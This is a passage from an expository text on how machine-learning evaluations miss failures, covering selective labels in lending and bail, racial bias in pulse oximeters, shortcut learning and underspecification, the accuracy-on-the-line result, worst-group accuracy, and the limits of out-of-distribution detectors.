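Leaving features out rests on the strong assumption that the developer knows how each feature relates to an outcome nobody has measured. If label errors are only independent random noise, extra features generally help and removing them does harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the real outcome for a small group of people where possible. A few hundred such cases may be too few to train a model on, but they can show which features to drop. Where even that is impossible, the researchers recommend simulation. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to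 fairer algorithms*, similarly advise checking how far a conclusion depends on assumptions about unobserved causes. Both approaches can show when the choice of assumption matters, but not which assumption is true.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

A proxy label exists for everyone in the dataset, but a lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 10% of the 600 default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 6% (60/1,000), if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 46% (460/1,000), if all 400 would have defaulted. A held-out test on the lender's past loans covers only approved applicants, so it can't narrow this range.

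*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which past decisions determine which cases have labels. This is common in medicine, where a doctor decides who gets a test, and in criminal justice, where a judge decides who goes free before trial. A lender that wants a model to approve people it used to reject needs to know whether they would have repaid, but it has no labels for them.

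Assuming that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same record leads to errors if the loan officer knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose 200 applicants have identical records. The officer phones their employers and learns that 100 have secure jobs, with a 5% risk of default, and 100 are about to lose theirs, with a 35% risk. She approves only the first 100. The default rate in the data for this record is then 5%, but if a model approved all 200 on that basis, the expected default rate would be 20%.

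*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines bail decisions. American judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant partly by predicting what the defendant would do if released. The data show crimes only for released defendants, and a judge may have released someone because of something in the courtroom that made release seem safe. Judges may also care about outcomes the model doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity, so a model that beats them on one measure could be worse on another.

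Differences between decision-makers offer a way around some of this. Lakkaraju's team call their version contraction. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and a strict officer approves 60% of hers while a lenient one approves 90%. Contraction starts with the people the lenient officer approved, whose outcomes the bank knows. It removes those the model rates riskiest until 60% of the lenient officer's original applicants remain. If these people defaulted at a lower rate than those the strict officer approved, the model chose better at the same approval rate. The comparison doesn't require guessing whether rejected applicants would have defaulted.

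The lenient officer's data also narrows the range. If she approved 900 of 1,000 applicants and 12% of those 900 defaulted, the rate among all her applicants is between 10.8% and 20.8%. Random assignment means that the other officers' applicants are similar, so roughly the same range applies to them, which is much narrower than 6% to 46%. Economists who studied bail judges in New York City extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. That gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it assumes the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judge.

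These methods fail if the officers don't receive similar applicants, for instance because difficult cases go to the most experienced one. They also provide no information about people whom every officer rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the experts knew, partly because there are no outcomes to learn from for the kinds of applicant that experts always reject. Its proposed solution in effect treats the experts' shared judgement as information about the missing outcome. This is reasonable for a disease that every doctor recognises at a glance, but for loans it could produce labels that reflect a prejudice all the officers share.

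*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) formally models decisions such as which job applicants to interview. In the model, training on past decisions can remove human biases only if those decisions were noisy enough that some people who would normally have been rejected got a chance. Otherwise the algorithm copies the bias or makes it worse. Kleinberg and colleagues found that bail judges seem to treat noise as useful information. This is bad for defendants, but the resulting inconsistency may make the judges' biases easier to study.

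*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on the rules of thumb people now use for evaluation with selective labels. They demonstrated it on real criminal-justice decisions. A simpler remedy, where the stakes allow it, is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. It would lose money on some of them but learn their outcomes directly. Few people would accept the same experiment with defendants whom judges consider dangerous.

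### An instrument that is less accurate for some patients

Instruments can also introduce errors into a record. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the finger, but skin pigment absorbs some of that light. Hospitals use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen, and it is an obvious input for a model that predicts whether a patient will get worse.

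In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with direct measurements from arterial blood taken within 10 minutes of each reading. They looked for occult hypoxemia, defined as a true oxygen level below 88% when the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 measurements (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
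| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them. Doctors usually take arterial blood only from patients they are worried about, which is another case of selective labels, so the rates may be different for healthier people.

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on general wards in the US Veterans Health Administration. Checking the oximeter once against a blood sample did not solve the problem. When the two matched, later readings were somewhat trustworthy for White patients but less so for Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that occult hypoxemia is probably more common in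 Black patients than in White patients, with other groups in between. Patients who have it tend to have worse outcomes, but the review found the evidence too limited to determine how much harm the racial difference causes, partly because studies defined outcomes differently.

A model can't distinguish a patient whose true oxygen level is 94% from one whose true level is 87% if the oximeter reads 94% for both. If the developer takes the label from arterial blood and scores Black and White patients separately, the test will show that the model misses low oxygen more often in Black patients. If the label also comes from the oximeter, such as "the reading fell below 88% within six hours", the same error affects both the input and the label. At Michigan's rates, about 117 of every 1,000 reassuring readings for Black patients would come from patients with dangerously low oxygen levels, compared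 with 36 of every 1,000 for White patients. The test could count all of these cases as correct negatives.

Adding race to the record would let a model raise its estimate of risk for Black patients on average, but it would not show which of them have low oxygen. Race is also only a rough guide to pigmentation. A more accurate instrument would be better.

Since 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended but not required that manufacturers test oximeters on people with varied skin tones. According to Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

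The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would strengthen the agency's advice. It cites concern about skin pigmentation, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is asking manufacturers to validate their devices across the full range of skin tones. A device that performs comparably across skin tones should carry a prominent statement saying so. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale could meet the new standard without major changes, and it generally intends to review those within 30 days.

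The draft has no legal force, and the final version would not bind manufacturers either. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is only a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so the agency will publish it if resources permit. Guidance on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier. This order is a little awkward because some of those devices will depend on oximeter readings.

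Philips (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a new sensor whose accuracy, according to the company, differed by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin. But Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* reports that since January 2026 a wearable that estimates blood oxygen may count as a wellness product, outside the rules for medical devices, if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that its readings have been validated, though the FDA has not made clear what this requires. Data from such products could still end up in training sets.

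### People whom the categories do not fit

The oximeter studies compared Black patients with White patients because hospitals record race but seldom record skin colour. Pigmentation varies widely within both groups, so the comparison probably understates the difference in oximeter accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. The FDA draft includes advice on printing the Monk Skin Tone chart, a scale of ten shades. Testers could use the chart to record something closer to pigmentation, which affects the oximeter's light.

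Researchers who use race categories must also decide how to classify people who belong to more than one. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever else that person reported. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with overlapping identities. A model could have performed unusually badly for those patients without much changing either group's average.

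Sometimes none of the labels a classifier can choose is correct. A classifier that labels photographs of faces as "male" or "female" is wrong about a nonbinary person, who is neither, whichever label it chooses. If nonbinary people make up 1% of the population, a model that is right about everyone else has an error rate of 1%, and all of its errors affect nonbinary people.

The held-out test can still show no errors if labellers had to choose between the same two answers as the model. It also wouldn't count an error if the model and a labeller both mistook a transgender woman for a man. Fairness measures don't help, because the developer can compare error rates for men and women, but the data has no field that identifies anyone else.

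Adding a third category would correct the list of options, but the classifier would still make errors because photographs don't reliably show gender identity. People with different identities can be indistinguishable to it. Self-reported labels would at least make these errors visible in a test. To avoid them, a developer would have to ask people their gender or build a system that doesn't need to know it.

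## How shortcuts and average scores hide failures

A model can also fail when its records contain everything it needs and its labels are correct. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Held-out records come from the same process as the training data, so the shortcut works just as well on them and the test score does not reveal the problem. But because the shortcut is in the record, a tester could expose it with cases where the shortcut fails.

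### A shortcut in the hospital timetable

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers built it using the medical records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product.

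Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, along with a long list of routine blood tests. If staff are worried about a patient, they may also order a shorter list at other hours. A creatinine result from 3 a.m. therefore suggests that staff were concerned, whatever the result was. The chart includes the time and the accompanying tests, so a model can score well partly by detecting the staff's concern. That link would not hold at a hospital with different ward rounds.

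To test for this shortcut, the team shifted all the times in the test charts by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also deleted the blood tests that were not directly related to kidney injury. A model that relied only on the patient's physiology should have given much the same answers, but performance fell, especially with both changes. Some of the drop may not be due to the shortcut because, as the team acknowledges, kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contained some medical information.

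Comparing different versions of the model gives better evidence. The team trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made during training). Their held-out scores were similar, but they responded very differently to the altered charts. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their yes-or-no decisions at mostly different points in patients' stays. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the times scored just as well on held-out charts, so that part of the shortcut wasn't needed to reach the same score.

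Other shortcuts do improve the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on held-out photographs. The ink wouldn't help if the classifier were used on patients before a doctor had examined them.

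A feature that never varied in training can also cause problems. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a model trained only on people with black hair became less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data and the test data reversed the correlation, the model's predictions also reversed.

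### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models with equally good held-out scores. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere, because developers cannot use the held-out test to choose between them. The team notes that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point, that only some models that do well on held-out data solve the problem in the intended way.

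Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number who could still catch the disease, and N the whole population. In a standard model,

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give 0.25, so they fit the early counts equally well. Yet at the peak, the first pair predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts 36%.

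The same thing happens in large neural networks. The team trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two of the models disagreed on about 16% of the standard test images, but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows objects in more varied settings. Between versions of a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images, disagreement fell to 6% and 25%.

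Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

Language models trained with different random seeds varied in how strongly they associated jobs with men or women. Researchers made 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are, then compared each version's scores for sentences about men, women and various jobs. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation had little relation to the version's accuracy, so a model could be accurate without relying on the stereotypes.

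### A random split that tests very little

A data split can look like a test of generalisation without being one. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, considers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. A developer might train on a random 80% and test on the rest. None of the test sums would appear in the training data, so a perfect score would look like good evidence that the model can add.

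But adding column by column takes only 200 rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry from the previous column. For example, 9 plus 7 with no carry gives 6 and carries 1. Each rule occurs in at least 45 of the 10,000 sums, so holding out a random fifth of the sums will almost never remove every example of a rule. Shintani tested a simple method that collects rules from the training sums and looks them up, and it got every held-out sum right on the random split. When the test sums contained pairs of final digits that were absent from training, it got none right. A version that also treated pairs such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as equal got 85% of those sums right. Neither version got any sums right on a split that held out long chains of carries.

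Shintani then trained a tiny language model on all 10,000 sums. It got 92% of a sample of them right, but less than 0.1% when the same sums had extra leading zeros, as in 049+007=0056. The zeros change only how the sums are written. The failure isn't very surprising, because this model learns what a digit means partly from its position in the line.

A second failure appeared in models that had also seen the longer format. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. Checking for a carry is therefore a shortcut that gives the right hundreds digit for all 10,000 sums. It fails on 241+320, where the hundreds digit should be 5. The model strongly preferred the digit the shortcut gives. Training on extra examples aimed at this mistake reversed the preference, but training on the same amount of repeated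 old data did not. The model still got fewer than 5% of three-digit sums completely right, because it made mistakes in the lower digits.

These models are far too small to show how well modern systems add. But the lesson about the split doesn't depend on their size, because a lookup table can pass the random test.

### Accuracy on the line

If models with equal scores can behave so differently, a held-out score might seem a poor guide to performance on other data. Yet it is often an excellent one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as logistic regression to large neural networks. They scored each model on a held-out test and on out-of-distribution data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line:

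Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset.

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. If the slope were 1 and the offset −0.5, models with held-out accuracies of 84% and 97.7% would score about 69% and 93% on the new data. All the models would lose accuracy, but their ranking would stay the same.

The fit was often very close. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line instead of away from it. Miller and colleagues conclude that where such a line holds, a developer can pick the model with the best held-out score for use in new conditions.

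This can be true even if training is underspecified. The models on these plots differ widely in held-out accuracy, while the 50 ImageNet classifiers with different seeds hardly differ. A line fitted across a wide range of scores may not help much in choosing between models at nearly the same point on it. In another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure had very similar scores for British people, but the rank correlation between those scores and the scores for people from other backgrounds was only 0.135.

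Under some shifts, the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new data disappears. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue samples from a new hospital, which had stained and imaged the tissue differently. Models with a held-out accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on these samples. The relationship is also much weaker when concept shift dominates.

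They partly explain when the line should hold. Suppose the records of each class form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one a classifier uses to separate the classes, so moving the clouds hardly affects any of the classifiers. Their theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. A change in a shortcut feature violates this condition because it moves the records along a direction that the models have learned to use.

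### From the line to the claim that shortcuts are rare

Some researchers take the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. They argue that a harmful shortcut raises held-out accuracy and lowers accuracy elsewhere, so the models that rely on it most should have the highest held-out scores and the lowest out-of-distribution scores. The line would then slope downwards, but most of the plotted lines slope upwards. Miller and colleagues did not conclude that harmful shortcuts are uncommon, and they warned that the line does not hold for every shift.

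The argument has a gap even if the scores fit the line perfectly. If every model relied on the same shortcut to the same degree, they might all score ten points lower on the new data, and their scores could still lie on a rising line. The slope can reveal a shortcut only if some models rely on it more than others.

An average over the new data can also hide a decline in part of it. Suppose model A has a held-out accuracy of 80% and model B has 90%. The new data contain 700 ordinary images and 300 images on which a shortcut leads to wrong answers. A gets 70% of the ordinary images and 60% of the shortcut images right, while B gets 90% and 40% right. Overall, A scores 67% and B 75%. On a plot of new-data accuracy against held-out accuracy, the points for A and B would lie on a rising line, although B scores 20 points lower than A on the shortcut images.

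*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a shortcut can bend the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy into a moon shape. Shortcuts also undermine a popular method that estimates accuracy on unlabeled new data from how often pairs of models agree. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy would suggest.

### Searching for the cases that reverse the line

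Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups in standard test sets. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the new data on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. It doesn't need any information about which groups exist. The steps are:

1. Train many models on the same data, and let aᵢ be the held-out accuracy of model i on the probit scale.
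2. Make a table Z with a row for each model and a column for each out-of-distribution case. Set Zᵢⱼ to 1 if model i classifies case j correctly and to 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give each case a value sⱼ, which is 1 if the case is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ. Let bᵢ(s) be this accuracy on the probit scale.
4. For a chosen subset size S, find the values of s that make the correlation between a and b(s) as low as possible.

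There are far too many subsets to try them all. The method therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term is a penalty that keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The search may miss the best subset.

The largest reversal was in chest x-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of x-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. The correlation between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all the images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.

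The team also trained models on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at three locations, then tested them on 6,122 photographs from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000. Many photographs outside the subset resembled the training data, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared images, so the better models may have been relying on daylight.

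### Can a search always find such a subset?

With 71,433 images to choose from, a search could probably find some on which the better models happened to do badly. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. The correlation was still negative in the last group, where it should have disappeared if the search had only found coincidences in the first. For the chest x-rays, it also persisted, though more weakly, when the models used to select images and those used to measure the correlation came from different families of network design.

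The team compared the selected cases with random cases and with those that models most often got wrong. The table shows the correlations from the appendix. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| Test data | Cases in subset | Selected cases | Selected cases (rank) | Random cases | Most misclassified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
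| Chest x-rays | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wild animals | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Tumours, one hospital | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random subsets show that a smaller sample alone doesn't reverse the correlation, and few people would have expected it to. The most misclassified cases are a more useful comparison, because the selected cases might reverse it simply by being difficult. Difficulty can't explain the reversal for the larger x-ray subset or the online comments, where the correlation on the most misclassified cases stayed strongly positive.

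The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold with rank correlations, which is true for the chest x-rays. But the rank correlation is close to zero for the wild animals and positive for the tumour images, so a few unusual models may account for much of the reversal. The search also found almost nothing in the sketches. This is disappointing for the method, but it is good evidence against the objection that the search could always produce a reversal.

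A large subset with a negative correlation may contain few images on which better models do worse. Suppose that out of 100 images, the better models do better on 25, equally well on 60 and worse on 15. A subset made of the 60 and the 15 would have a strongly negative correlation, although only the 15 cause it. The figure of 55,000 x-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on three-quarters of the images. The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy they lose. It could be −1 even if each improvement in held-out accuracy came with a drop of only a hundredth of a point on the subset.

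Testing new models doesn't rule out wrong labels either, because better models contradict a wrong label more often and are marked wrong for it. Hospitals may also draw the line between normal and abnormal differently. The comparison with the hardest cases doesn't settle this, because a wrong label can reverse the trend on an image without making that image one of the hardest.

Another result counts slightly against wrong labels as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that match images to text, without training them on these datasets. Models with higher accuracy on the original data also did better on the selected cases, with a correlation of 0.94 for the x-rays. If wrong labels were the main cause, one would expect a reversal here too. But the datasets may have been in the models' training data, and the team warns against treating the result as a sign of robustness.

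It is also unclear which shortcuts are responsible. In the x-ray subset, 68% of the images were labeled with less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the images, a real but small difference. When the team asked AI models what distinguished the selected images in other datasets, the models gave inconsistent answers, which included "x-ray or radiographic" for one set of everyday photographs.

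The study therefore shows that a rising line doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts, since the x-ray and comment data have both a strong rising line and large subsets where the line slopes downward. The study doesn't establish how common or how harmful those shortcuts are.

### Reporting the worst group

A simple remedy is to report the accuracy for each group and judge the model by the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(f(x) = y | g).

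In the example with models A and B, the worst-group accuracy is 60% for A and 40% for B, so the 700 ordinary images no longer hide the decline. A developer may still prefer B, but will know that choosing it means accepting a 20-point drop in worst-group accuracy.

This requires a record of each case's group, so it can't help with groups the record leaves out. The choice of groups also matters. Miller and colleagues scored their satellite models by accuracy in the worst region of the world, and the points still lay close to a rising line. Regions were a sensible choice, but a shortcut that causes errors on a few images in every region would hardly affect that score.

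OODSelect can suggest groups that nobody recorded, but it needs labelled cases from the new setting and hundreds or thousands of trained models, and the groups it finds may have no clear description. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so that other researchers can test on them without repeating the search, though a very different kind of model might fail on other cases.

Each group must also be large enough to measure. This is often difficult, because the cases that expose a shortcut may be rare. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), the weaker the shortcut feature, the smaller this minority has to be in the training data before the model fails elsewhere. With k groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for group g of

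√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n_g) ),

where n_g is the number of test cases in the group. All k margins then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a model for skin conditions on patients with four skin types. The most common type had 2,619 test cases and the rarest had 109. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the most common type and 15 for the rarest, so a ten-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

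The lowest group score is also biased downwards. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten groups, and the test has 100 cases from each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 85% on average. A developer could spend months trying to fix a group whose low score was due to chance. Testing the apparent worst group again on fresh cases would avoid this.

Even a precise worst-group score applies only to the model that produced it. The ten skin models differed only in their random seed, yet some would have shown larger performance gaps between skin types than others. Much of this variation was consistent with chance, but for one type, with 798 cases, it appeared systematic (p = 0.03). A developer who retrains a model with the same code and data should therefore measure every group again.

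## What out-of-distribution detectors can and cannot catch

An out-of-distribution detector warns users when a model receives a record unlike its training data. A hospital could use one to tell doctors when to disregard a prediction and examine the patient themselves. The detector computes a score s(x) for each record x and raises a warning if the score is below a threshold λ. Otherwise, the record passes as in-distribution.

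Developers typically choose the threshold λ so that 95% of in-distribution records pass, as Ming, Yin and Li explain in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They can do this without any out-of-distribution records, but the detector will wrongly flag the other 5% of in-distribution records.

### How detectors compute a score

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the score is the highest of these:

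s(x) = max over labels k of p(y = k | x).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this score remains highly competitive with newer ones on standard tests.

Another approach trains a second model to estimate the density p(x), which is roughly how closely the training records cluster around x, and sets s(x) = log p(x). *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning, which is that the classifier probably had too few examples to learn from where the density is low.

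Developers can also measure distance between internal states. Let e(x) be the internal state in the network's second-to-last layer, μ_c the average of e(x) over training records with label c, and Σ a matrix that describes how the training states vary around those averages. A common score is

s(x) = −min over labels c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training states vary little.

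### False alarms when unusual records are rare

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random in-distribution record gets a higher score than a random out-of-distribution one. Unlike the share of warnings that are correct, AUROC doesn't depend on how common out-of-distribution records are.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, and the scores for ordinary and unusual records follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary records will catch about 75% of unusual ones. If half of 10,000 records are unusual, the detector raises about 3,760 correct warnings and 250 false ones, so 94% of its warnings are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 are unusual, it raises seven or eight correct warnings and about 500 false ones, so about one warning in 67 is correct. A busy doctor would probably soon ignore them all.

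Test sets can make this problem easy to miss. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) reports that anomalies make up more than half of the test data in some collections, though they are very rare in most real settings.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image reduced its successes in simulation from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier to use OpenVLA's internal states to recognise the last steps before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972. But even with the threshold set so that 95% of steps with clear images were not flagged, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with clear images. Some of those warnings may have been justified,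 since OpenVLA often failed with clear images too. The AUROC probably overstates the classifier's performance, because the training and test attempts shared the same tasks and starting positions.

### Why no score can separate identical records

Let w₁ be a familiar real case and w₂ a new one with the same record, so that φ(w₁) = φ(w₂) = x. Then

s(φ(w₁)) = s(x) = s(φ(w₂)).

At any threshold, the detector flags both cases or neither. The proof assumes nothing about s, so it covers confidence, density, distance and any combination of them. It also covers scores based on the model's internal states, because the model computes those states from x.

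The same reasoning applies to whole populations. Let P be the distribution of records from familiar cases, Q the distribution of records from new cases, and A the set of records that trigger a warning. The detector catches a share Q(A) of the new cases and raises false alarms for a share P(A) of the familiar ones. The gap between these shares can't exceed the largest difference between P and Q on any set of records:

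Q(A) − P(A) ≤ max over sets B of [Q(B) − P(B)].

If P and Q are the same, the right-hand side is zero. A detector that flags 75% of the new cases must also flag 75% of the familiar ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Comparing large batches of records wouldn't help, because both batches would come from the same distribution. The two hospitals whose patients had identical charts are an example.

### Different records, similar internal states

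A detector can also fail when the records clearly differ. A classifier is trained to separate its own labels, so it may not preserve differences that don't help with this. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's internal states for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

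To test how much of this problem any distance score could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a model's internal states for both familiar and new images, though a real detector's developer wouldn't have the new ones. Even with one of the largest image models available, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

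Distance scores did considerably worse than this classifier, partly because most directions in the internal states are irrelevant to a particular change. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of new images worsened detection on others, so a developer would have to know what kind of unusual record to expect.

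Confidence can also mislead a detector, because a model can be unsure about a familiar image that contains several objects and very sure about a picture of stripes that belongs to none of its categories. Across 14 image models, confidence thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Out-of-distribution inputs are harder to detect when a classifier relies on shortcuts. Ming and colleagues trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and varied the share of training images that showed birds against their usual background. When that share rose from 50% to 90%, the detector wrongly accepted 57% of images from one unrelated collection, up from 20%. For landscapes without birds, the error rate rose from 60% to 74%, but this increase is less certain because results varied by about 12 points between training runs. The classifiers labelled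 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which is consistent with relying on the background.

With 70% of birds against their usual background, switching from the confidence score to the Mahalanobis score cut the share of unrelated images that passed from 48% to 1%. The share of empty landscapes that passed fell only from 75% to 69%. Ming and colleagues therefore recommend testing detectors on images that contain the shortcut but not the object.

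### Why density models prefer simple images

Estimated density can fail badly as a measure of whether a record is unusual, even though it seems like the most direct one. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the typical house-number image had about 2^3,300 times the density of the typical CIFAR-10 image.

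*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10 for this kind of model and pair of datasets, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would fix this case but not the general problem, because when Nalisnick and colleagues trained the model on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

The failure occurs in several kinds of network. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by the density each network gave them. Smooth images with plain backgrounds generally received the highest densities and busy images the lowest. One network ranked the test images almost the same way after training on a single complicated image as after training on the full dataset, with a correlation of about 0.95. The main exception was a network designed for much larger images.

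One proposed fix is to flag inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be unlike any ordinary sample. For example, a standard normal distribution in D dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √D away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether log p(x) is close to its average for in-distribution data. This check detected the new images in several cases where the original method had failed.

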